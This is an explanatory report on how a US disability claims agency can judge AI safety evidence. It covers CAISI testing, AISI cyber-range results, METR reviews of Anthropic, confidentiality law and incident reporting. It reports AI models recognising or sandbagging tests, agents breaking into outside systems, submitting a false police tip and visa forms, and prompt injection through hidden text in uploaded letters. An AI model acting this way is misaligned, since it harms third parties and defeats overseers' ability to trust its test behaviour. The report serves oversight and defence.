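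The main formal link is a memorandum that CAISI signed with GSA in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* says the memorandum supports USAi, GSA's platform for providing AI tools to federal agencies. GSA described the aim as clearer and more consistent ways to test systems before agencies use them. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI will contribute measurement frameworks, guidelines for assessing systems before deployment, and tools for measuring their performance afterwards.

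This guideline should help the disability agency design its own test, but it doesn't provide test results. None of these announcements includes a commitment to share with agencies the findings from CAISI's work with developers. The agency will probably do better to ask the developer, through its vendor, because the developer may be free to answer even if CAISI isn't. It could ask whether CAISI tested this version of the model, whether the safeguards were on, and what the developer changed as a result.

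Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, says that the 26 June letter allowed government agencies and major companies to use Mythos 5. The executive order also directs Homeland Security to help agencies get covered frontier models for cyber defense. Agencies with access to a model can run it themselves, but access doesn't entitle them to the NSA's assessment.

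Enforcement affects agencies whether or not they see the evidence. If the claims assistant had been running on Fable 5, examiners would have had no summaries on the morning of Monday 15 June. At 40,000 claims a year, about 1,700 would have come in before the model returned. A contract term requiring 30 days' notice of changes would not have helped, because the developer itself had only 90 minutes.

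The vendor could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, but the agency wouldn't have tested the assistant on that model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check their validation requirements before rerouting work this way. An agency could prepare by testing a second model.

Since Fable 5's return, when the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. An agency that tested only Fable 5 could therefore get some of its summaries from a model it hadn't tested. In a claims product, the notice might reach the vendor's software but not the examiner's screen, so the contract should require the vendor to record which model produced each summary.

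### What a hacking benchmark leaves out

The executive order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't become a covered frontier model. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks in general, and CAISI has also published results on science and mathematics. But the agreements don't commit the government to running a fixed set of tests on every model.

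The order also leaves a gap because it mostly covers the period just before a developer shares a model with partners, whereas OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The government could have looked for that kind of behavior beforehand only if the developer had invited it in during development. The September accord addresses this more directly. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed that by 31 December they would announce internal controls against models entering systems in unexpected ways and hire outside auditors.

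For the disability agency, the largest omission is everything related to claims, such as whether a model misses diagnoses. CAISI might test whether a model resists hidden instructions, since that is a security question, but the order's benchmark measures a model's ability to attack other systems. A model could score very low on that benchmark and still follow instructions hidden in white text in a claimant's letter.

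Many agency tools will also run on small, cheap models that fall far below the NSA's threshold. That suggests they are less able to attack a power grid, but it also means the government may never have tested them.

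## Judging whether test information can be relied on

Suppose the developer of the model behind the claims assistant sends the disability agency a 200-page system card and an outside evaluator's report. Both describe how some version of the model behaved under certain conditions, so the agency has to work out whether the results apply to the product it is buying and how much to rely on them. It helps to start from the decision the agency has to make. If it is deciding whether to let claimants upload their own letters, the results on hidden instructions could change its mind, but the chapter on chemical weapons probably couldn't.

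For each result that could affect the decision, the agency can check:

| Check | What to look for | If it's missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Exact model name, snapshot and test date | Ask the developer what has changed since, and rerun the agency's own tests |
| Safeguards and tools | Which filters were on, and which files, software and networks the model could use | Don't apply the result to the product |
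| Effort | Attempts per task, time or token limits, and any tuning for the test | Treat a low score on a dangerous task as a minimum |
| Test cases | Where the prompts came from, and their wording and language | Test on the agency's own cases |
| Test awareness | How often the model recognized a test, and whether its behavior then changed | Give good behavior less weight |
| Tester | Who ran the test, who chose them and who could block publication | Treat it as the developer's own evidence |
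| Omissions | A statement of what the developer removed, and why | Ask to read the full version in confidence |

### Whether the testers used the same system

A model's name doesn't identify its version. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", its simulated company network, the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. A newer checkpoint with the same name, a copy saved later in training, succeeded in six of ten, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. But the newer checkpoint also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

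A system card can also combine results from several versions of a model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI blogger thezvi describes a check in which Anthropic drew 1,000 test transcripts from a mix that included the final model and two partly trained snapshots. This is a reasonable way to catch a problem early, but a combined figure doesn't show how the model an agency would buy performs on its own.

The meaning of a test result depends on whether the safeguards were on. Hacking scores measured with the safeguards off don't describe the version that customers use. If a developer measured a refusal rate with its own filters on, that rate may not apply to a vendor's product that runs the model without them.

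Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic revised an earlier risk assessment for chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. So the agency should ask whether the developer has a safeguard and when the developer last confirmed that it was working.

Tools matter because a model that can only produce text can't email a claimant's file to a stranger. If the assistant can open attachments and search the claims database, the agency needs results from tests in which the model could do the same.

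### How hard the testers tried

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Evaluators call drawing out a model's full ability *elicitation*. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Tests of usefulness tend to overstate ability instead, because a vendor that spends weeks tuning its instructions for one benchmark may report better performance than the agency's examiners will see in practice.

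AISI reports how much effort went into testing models on "The Last Ones". It plots the average number of steps each model completed against the tokens spent, up to 100 million, and gives the number of runs behind each line. For three of the older models, the average covers 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that, so readers can see that the later part of those lines is less certain.

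Developers sometimes admit that they didn't try hard enough to get a model's best performance on a test. According to thezvi, Anthropic reported that it had under-elicited Opus 4.6 on a test of whether the model could time harmful actions well, and that this weakened its confidence in the result. A buyer should treat such a result as missing rather than as a pass.

### An invented example: a 99.5 per cent refusal rate

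In this invented example, an agency opens a chatbot to the public and expects two million queries a year. It estimates that 0.1 per cent of them, or 2,000, will ask for something harmful. The developer reports that the model refuses 99.5 per cent of harmful requests. If the model does equally well in service, it will answer the other 0.5 per cent, or about ten harmful requests a year.

Whether ten answers are acceptable depends on what they contain. Ten answers on how to exaggerate a back injury are a nuisance, but a single answer that gives a violent man his former wife's new address could get her killed.

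The estimate of ten also assumes that the developer's test prompts resemble what the public will send. Suppose the developer tested only blunt requests in English. Of the 2,000 real requests, 1,800 are of this kind, and nine of them get through. In the other 200, people spread the request over several messages, pretend to be caseworkers or write in another language. If the model refuses only 80 per cent of these, another 40 get through. The total is then 49, nearly five times what the agency expected, even though the developer's figure is accurate for the prompts it tested.

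The number of test prompts matters too. If the 99.5 per cent came from 1,000 prompts with five failures, the true failure rate on prompts of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent, or between 3 and 23 failures a year. More prompts would narrow this range but wouldn't correct for a poor choice of prompts. The agency can get a better estimate by collecting the harmful requests people send during a pilot, including those the model answered, and rerunning them on each new version.

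### Tests that a model can recognize

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. In 2025, Anthropic and two outside evaluators found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model openly showed that it recognized a test about 13 per cent of the time, for example by telling an automated tester that it thought it was being tested.

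A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's researchers therefore found patterns of activity inside the model that were associated with fake or suspicious material, and suppressed them. The model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so its awareness of tests explained only part of its good results.

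The problem persists. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that in August 2026 Anthropic thought its models might recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believed. Anthropic also warned that a model might *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. For Opus 4.6, it had used another model to check the 1,000 transcripts for signs of sandbagging. thezvi doubts that a model hiding its abilities would reveal this in its visible reasoning, and that seems right for the most capable models, which matter most here.

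Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, points out that finding no bad behavior in a pre-release assessment is evidence of good behavior only if the assessment would reliably have detected bad behavior. So an agency should look for a report that describes problems the same methods have caught before, preferably including some that the testers planted.

Agencies have one advantage over developers because they can test a model on real cases. A developer usually has to invent a scenario, and a model may notice that it is artificial. The disability agency can run closed claims through the interface it normally uses, so that the test looks like routine work. This requires the same privacy precautions as any other use of real files.

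### The UK's hardest cyber range

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its most difficult *cyber range* (a simulated network for testing attacks). AISI published most of the details the checks require, so this result is a good one for practicing them.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would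 beat it.

Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login credentials. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research section by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs imply that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is above about 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

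GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73 million tokens. Even its fastest run, at about $50, probably used more than 20 million tokens. If AISI had stopped each run at 10 million tokens, it might well have reported that the model couldn't complete the task.

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. No security team was watching or responding, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in setting up the router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI therefore treats the result as an attack by someone who already has a foothold. However, it also thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could raise these scores.

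Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a more mixed picture of the older of the two successful models. In tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges and none of the "elite" ones. The two results are compatible, because finding unknown flaws in real products is a different task from taking over a simulated network. (The model solved only 30 per cent of the medium challenges, so the labels are evidently a loose guide to what a model finds difficult.)

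If the claims assistant ran on GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI's result would be a strong reason to limit what the assistant can reach. A hidden instruction in a claimant's letter could in principle turn the assistant into an attacker already inside the network, which is roughly where the models started in AISI's test. An assistant that can read one claim at a time and connect to nothing else could do much less damage. The result wouldn't show that the assistant was likely to attack the agency, because AISI told the model to attack and used a version that the vendor can't sell. It also wouldn't help anyone judge the quality of the assistant's summaries.

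The agency's security office can infer more, whichever model the agency buys. A small, well-configured but unmonitored network can be compromised in less than a day, for less than a consultant charges for an hour. This doesn't prove that the agency's network would be compromised, or that its staff would miss the attack. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave the same caveats, but thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organizations' networks unaided. He advised treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

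The result is relevant to the security office even though the safeguards were off. Haigh expects models with downloadable weights to reach a similar level during 2027, and people who run their own copy of a model can remove its safeguards. The test is therefore a fair indication of the capabilities attackers may soon have. The time taken is also useful to know, because a 15-hour attack could be over before anyone looks if staff review alarms only once a day.

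### What each level of access adds

Most system cards are developers' accounts of their own tests. A developer decides which tests to run and report, usually with a launch date in mind. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in October 2026 because he thought AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. thezvi quotes his explanation in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. His resignation doesn't show that any published figure was wrong.

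Outside evaluators have less reason to make the model look good, but their findings depend on what the developer lets them see. With *query access*, an evaluator sends the model inputs and studies the outputs, much as the disability agency does. That can be enough for a hacking test if the developer supplies a version without safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the developer's monitoring works or what has already gone wrong inside the company.

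To answer those questions, an evaluator needs *access to internal records*, such as test logs, incident reports and the raw reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' safety practices, had such access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a pilot study of the AI agents the companies use internally. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) presents the results. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) explained that deeper access had let it put limits on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

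Just preparing records for an outsider can reveal problems. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. In August, Anthropic staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The July disclosure was honest, but a buyer relying on it would not have known about the fourth incident.

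Internal records also cover models that outsiders cannot query. METR estimated in November that progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's latest system card had put it at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to METR's use of data on unreleased models. The difference is small relative to METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that data on the unreleased models showed the faster pace had continued, whereas the public models alone could have suggested a single jump.

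Evaluators with *access to staff and systems* can check whether a company's practice matches its documents. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August, where they could examine internal code and question some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents that the company hadn't known about. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

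*Access to the weights* lets researchers examine and alter what happens inside a model. Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5 required it, so an outsider who could only send queries couldn't have repeated the work. Outsiders rarely get this much access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, but that the model's architecture, customer data and legally privileged material remain off limits.

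The public tends to see less of the evidence when evaluators have deeper access. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. Anthropic removed from the November study most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up. That may be a good reason, but the removal leaves an agency relying on METR's judgment. Before doing so, the agency should check whether METR was free to state that Anthropic had removed something important, as it was in this case.

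### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had in mid-July, including one it used only internally. One chapter is about *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misbehavior it knew about would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also expected monitoring and other controls to stop most of the remaining routes to catastrophe. It rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

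In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It found the evidence in Anthropic's report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

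The rating was low because the models of July 2026 had limited ability. Each new release is more capable, so an agency that buys a model released in December can't reuse the rating.

METR also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold them, since an account of what a monitor missed could help someone evade it. Even so, the published parts of a report may not be representative of the whole.

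METR states the limits of its review at the start. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments, and none of the changes altered a conclusion. An agency should look for a similar statement in any outside review, and ask for one if it is missing.

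METR has often accepted Anthropic's risk ratings while questioning the arguments for them, so an official who read only the ratings would miss METR's reservations. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but found some of the supporting claims weak and urged more work on test awareness. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. In November, with much more access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

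None of this measures how often a model misses a diagnosis. The finding on monitoring does matter to the disability agency, though, because the agency shouldn't count on the developer to notice when the model misbehaves in a claims product, and so needs its own logs and someone to read them.

### The auditors promised in the White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 should lead to more outside reviews. Under the terms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and an outside auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls "are operating as intended".

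That is a narrower question than whether a model is safe. Suppose a company's monitor flags any attempt by a model to connect to an outside network. An auditor could confirm that it flags every attempt and still miss that the model is deleting files, which the monitor wasn't designed to detect. The accord also doesn't require the auditor to examine accuracy, bias or resistance to hidden instructions.

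Company representatives and administration officials met on 3 December to set dates. According to the White House statement that CNA quotes, the companies have until 31 December to form the internal team that checks the monitoring, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for controls to keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The White House announced no date for a first audit report, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor has tested anything.

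The audit reports go to the board committee. Under the accord's published terms and deadlines, a company doesn't have to publish them or send them to the White House, CAISI or any other part of the government. The only disclosure with a deadline is the announcement due by 31 December. Companies may tell officials more in meetings, but they don't have to. The accord includes no penalty for a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor, though it mentions that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

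The accord calls for an "independent" auditor but lets the company choose it. Anthropic has proposed a stricter standard. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic thinks an evaluator needs financial and operational independence, enough access, freedom to publish, and expertise, including the ability to tell when a test has failed. Among its own evaluators, METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, cannot.

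Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison leaves out that bank examiners work for the government and can stay even if the bank dislikes their findings, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

An agency that wants to use one of these audits will have to ask for it, through the vendor if necessary. If the developer won't share the report, it might agree to provide a letter from the auditor that lists the model versions and controls examined, the dates of the audit, the access the auditor had, and any failures not yet fixed. A letter stating only that the controls operate as intended wouldn't help much, because the agency wouldn't know what they were intended to do.

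## Sharing safety information and reporting incidents

An auditor's letter or a CAISI test result can help the disability agency only if whoever holds it is free to share it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others. An incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event. Confidentiality law mainly restricts information sharing, while the United States still has few binding rules on incident reporting.

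### What keeps a developer's information confidential

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Exemption 4 of the act lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from a person or company. Starting in the 1970s, courts generally protected companies' mandatory submissions only if releasing them would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

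The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store took in from food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether information provided without that assurance also qualifies.

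An unpublished red-team report that a developer gives CAISI in confidence would easily meet that standard. Results that CAISI produces itself are harder to withhold under Exemption 4 because CAISI didn't obtain them from the developer, although they may reveal information that the developer supplied. Since 2016, an agency that wants to withhold a record has also had to foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids disclosure.

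FOIA doesn't stop CAISI from sharing information with the disability agency. But the disability agency can't use FOIA to get the report, because the act lets a "person" request records, and the statutory definition of that word excludes federal agencies. *Argus Leader* may also make sharing harder, because it gives developers a reason to insist on a promise of confidentiality before they hand anything over, and a broadly worded promise could prevent sharing with other agencies as well as the public.

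The Trade Secrets Act is stricter. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets or confidential business information, unless the law authorizes the disclosure. Those convicted lose their jobs and can be imprisoned for up to a year. Courts have generally read the act as covering at least everything in Exemption 4, so officials usually have to withhold a report from a journalist if the exemption allows them to.

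The act doesn't specifically address transfers between agencies. A transfer for an official purpose is probably lawful in many cases, but a CAISI employee who shares information to help another office takes a personal risk that it isn't. The Paperwork Reduction Act helps somewhat. It lets agencies exchange what they obtain through a "collection of information" if no other law forbids it, and it extends the penalties for unlawful disclosure to the recipients. But a collection normally means asking ten or more people or companies the same questions, which describes an industry survey better than a test of one developer's model.

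Nondisclosure terms can restrict the use of information more than either statute does. Executive Order 14409 provides for these terms but leaves the details to the unpublished framework. If an agreement let CAISI use a developer's information only for national security work, CAISI couldn't use it to advise a benefits office, even in confidence. CAISI also has cooperative research and data agreements with outside groups such as METR and RAND, according to NIST (2026). The statute on cooperative research agreements protects a partner's confidential business information and lets the government keep some of the resulting findings confidential for up to five years.

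Finally, officials can classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. A reader must then have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know it for official work. The manager of a claims office may need the information but lack a clearance. An evaluator could write an unclassified warning, such as "don't let this version open attachments from the public", but someone must be assigned to write it and must know which agencies use the model.

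### Following one weakness to the claims office

Government evaluators have sometimes published their findings, which any agency could read. In 2024, the American and British institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that jailbreaks had produced "answers that should have been prevented", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. But the finding was general, and the institutes noted that it matched existing research on other AI systems.

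Suppose CAISI now tests the model behind the claims assistant and finds that white text in an uploaded letter reliably gets past a safeguard. The disability agency has been using the model for six months. The finding would have to travel like this:

| Step | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The developer lets CAISI test the model | Permitted | The agreements are voluntary |
| CAISI tells the developer | Permitted | Feedback is a purpose of the agreements, but no published rule requires it |
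| CAISI tells other members of the TRAINS Taskforce | Permitted | The developer's terms and any classification still apply |
| The developer fixes the weakness | Permitted | CAISI can't order a fix |
| CAISI or another taskforce member tells the disability agency | Missing | No published rule requires it or sets out a procedure |
| The developer tells the vendor | Missing, unless their contract requires it | The vendor may be only a small customer |
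| The vendor tells the agency | Missing, unless the contract covers newly found weaknesses | GSA's clause mainly covers changes |
| The agency reassesses the risk and mitigates it or stops the use | Required | M-25-21 applies, but the agency has to know about the weakness |
| The agency tells CISA if an attacker exploits the weakness | Required | This applies if the attack is a security incident on a federal system |
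| CISA warns other agencies | Permitted | CISA can also order civilian agencies to act |

In March 2026, the taskforce consisted of CAISI, Homeland Security (including CISA), the Energy and Defense Departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. None of these handles civilian disability claims, but CISA could still reach the claims office because it can issue binding security directives to civilian agencies. In Executive Order 14409, the White House told CISA to issue such directives, as appropriate, to speed up the defense of civilian systems. CISA sits on the taskforce that might hear of the weakness first, but it has no published duty to warn civilian agencies about what it learns there.

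The order also created a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. White text that fools a model may not count as a software vulnerability. Even if it did, the agency couldn't install a patch, because only the developer, host or vendor can change the service.

The vendor's duties have a similar gap. GSA's clause gives the vendor seven days to report a change that materially weakens the safeguards, but this weakness was there when the agency started using the model. If the developer trains a fix into a new version, the vendor must give 30 days' notice of the replacement. The agency could then learn that a new model was coming, but not why it should stop accepting uploads in the meantime.

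If someone exploits the weakness to read another claimant's records, the agency must report the incident, even though nobody was required to warn it beforehand. CISA's *Information Collection Request* notes that each agency must notify and consult CISA about information security incidents involving federal systems. For a major incident, the agency must also tell Congress within seven days.

The agency can close part of the gap by contract. It should require the vendor to report any newly discovered weakness that affects the agency's use, whoever found it, and ask the vendor to get the same commitment from the developer. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop also saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. The agency should also reserve the right to share test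 results with CISA, CAISI and other agencies that use the product, since M-25-22 protects only sharing within the agency.

### Ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and testing

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. They are voluntary and mainly concern long tasks with little human supervision, although companies that deploy agents can use them too. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets them out in five stages:

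| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place<br>2. Get staff and the organization ready | Give agents the least access they need; hold drills; have leaders accept the risk before a run |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and protect the monitors | Plant "canaries" that reveal an agent outside its boundary; keep agents away from the logs |
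| Respond | 5. Keep and analyze evidence<br>6. Limit or shut down the activity | Save weights and records of rejected actions; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly | Give victims timelines and transcripts; report near-misses too |

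Under the ninth practice, an organization first meets its legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and then voluntarily tells CAISSI (CAISI's new name) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center what the agent did without permission and why. Under the tenth, it shares details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

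The practices center on the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. A "near-miss" is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. If an attacker's hidden text tells the agent what to do, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, so it isn't primarily a control incident. The white-text attack on the claims assistant would therefore fall outside the definition, though it might well be a cybersecurity incident. A missed diagnosis by the assistant would probably be neither a control incident nor a cybersecurity incident.

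NIST guidance may eventually cover errors like the missed diagnosis. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Until then, an agency has to define reportable errors in its own contract.

An executive at the security company Mitiga criticizes the practices for overlooking the organizations that agents break into. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, he counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. His firm has an interest in selling protection, and the eighth practice does cover notice to victims, including those whose systems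 were only used to reach another target. But he is right that the practices are not written for these organizations. They give an agency that runs a public website little guidance on detecting when an AI system in someone else's test has accessed its site. He sensibly advises keeping audit logs long enough that they are still available if a developer is slow to notify victims.

### Claude's visits to government websites

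On 9 October, a week before the practices came out, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside organizations' websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local agencies. The models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they shouldn't have, and got around restrictions on public data. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) adds that in two cases they obtained data for free that normally costs money. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of the behavior as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

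In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but didn't explicitly prohibit submitting forms. On 18 July, it filled in a police form about an unsolved murder, claiming that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

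Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The company stopped the testing process and added a check for future tests. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 days of the 81-day delay. A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident, as California's does for far more serious events, could have shortened only the last nine days. Better monitoring might have prevented most of the earlier delay.

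Anthropic was also slow to detect the hacking incidents it had disclosed in July. It began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, but the earliest incidents it found dated from April.

Claude also submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. All were incomplete, so the department didn't process them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* notes that the public learned this from a department spokesman. Anthropic's report named no outside organization because some of those affected asked it not to.

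Anthropic says it notified every agency involved, briefed the White House and found "minimal real-world impact". That assessment seems fair for the incidents whose details are public. But an agency with a similar form can't easily learn from a case if it doesn't know whose site was involved or which weakness the model used. The secrecy was partly for the victims' benefit, and the agencies involved could end it themselves, as the State Department and the Philadelphia police did.

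OpenAI has had similar incidents. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that OpenAI's agents interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Transluce, an outside laboratory, also recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the Education Department's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI.

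### Is reporting now compulsory?

The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, responded to Anthropic's disclosure by announcing that companies must notify affected parties and fix the harm. President Trump had created the task force five days earlier under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A spokesman for the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead the task force, said disclosure was "not optional".

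The legal force of this demand is doubtful. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying an Axios report, found no stated penalty or means of checking compliance. On 17 October, Clayton still described mandatory reporting as something the task force was considering, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A company might comply anyway because it saw what Commerce did to Fable 5, but it would have to guess what counts as an incident and how soon to report it.

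The task force's recommendations are due by 1 February 2027. Its job includes reviewing how agencies learn of AI breaches, jailbreaks and other failures, as Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports, so it could fill the gap between CAISI and the claims office. Congress is considering a narrower rule, a Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. (The Defense Department's existing 15-business-day procedure concerns untruthful or biased outputs.)

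A lawsuit can reveal information that no reporting rule covers. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. To prove this, the state will probably seek internal records of what OpenAI knew about its agents and how it contained them. A court could order OpenAI to hand over these records but keep trade secrets under seal, and federal agencies aren't entitled to the state's copies.

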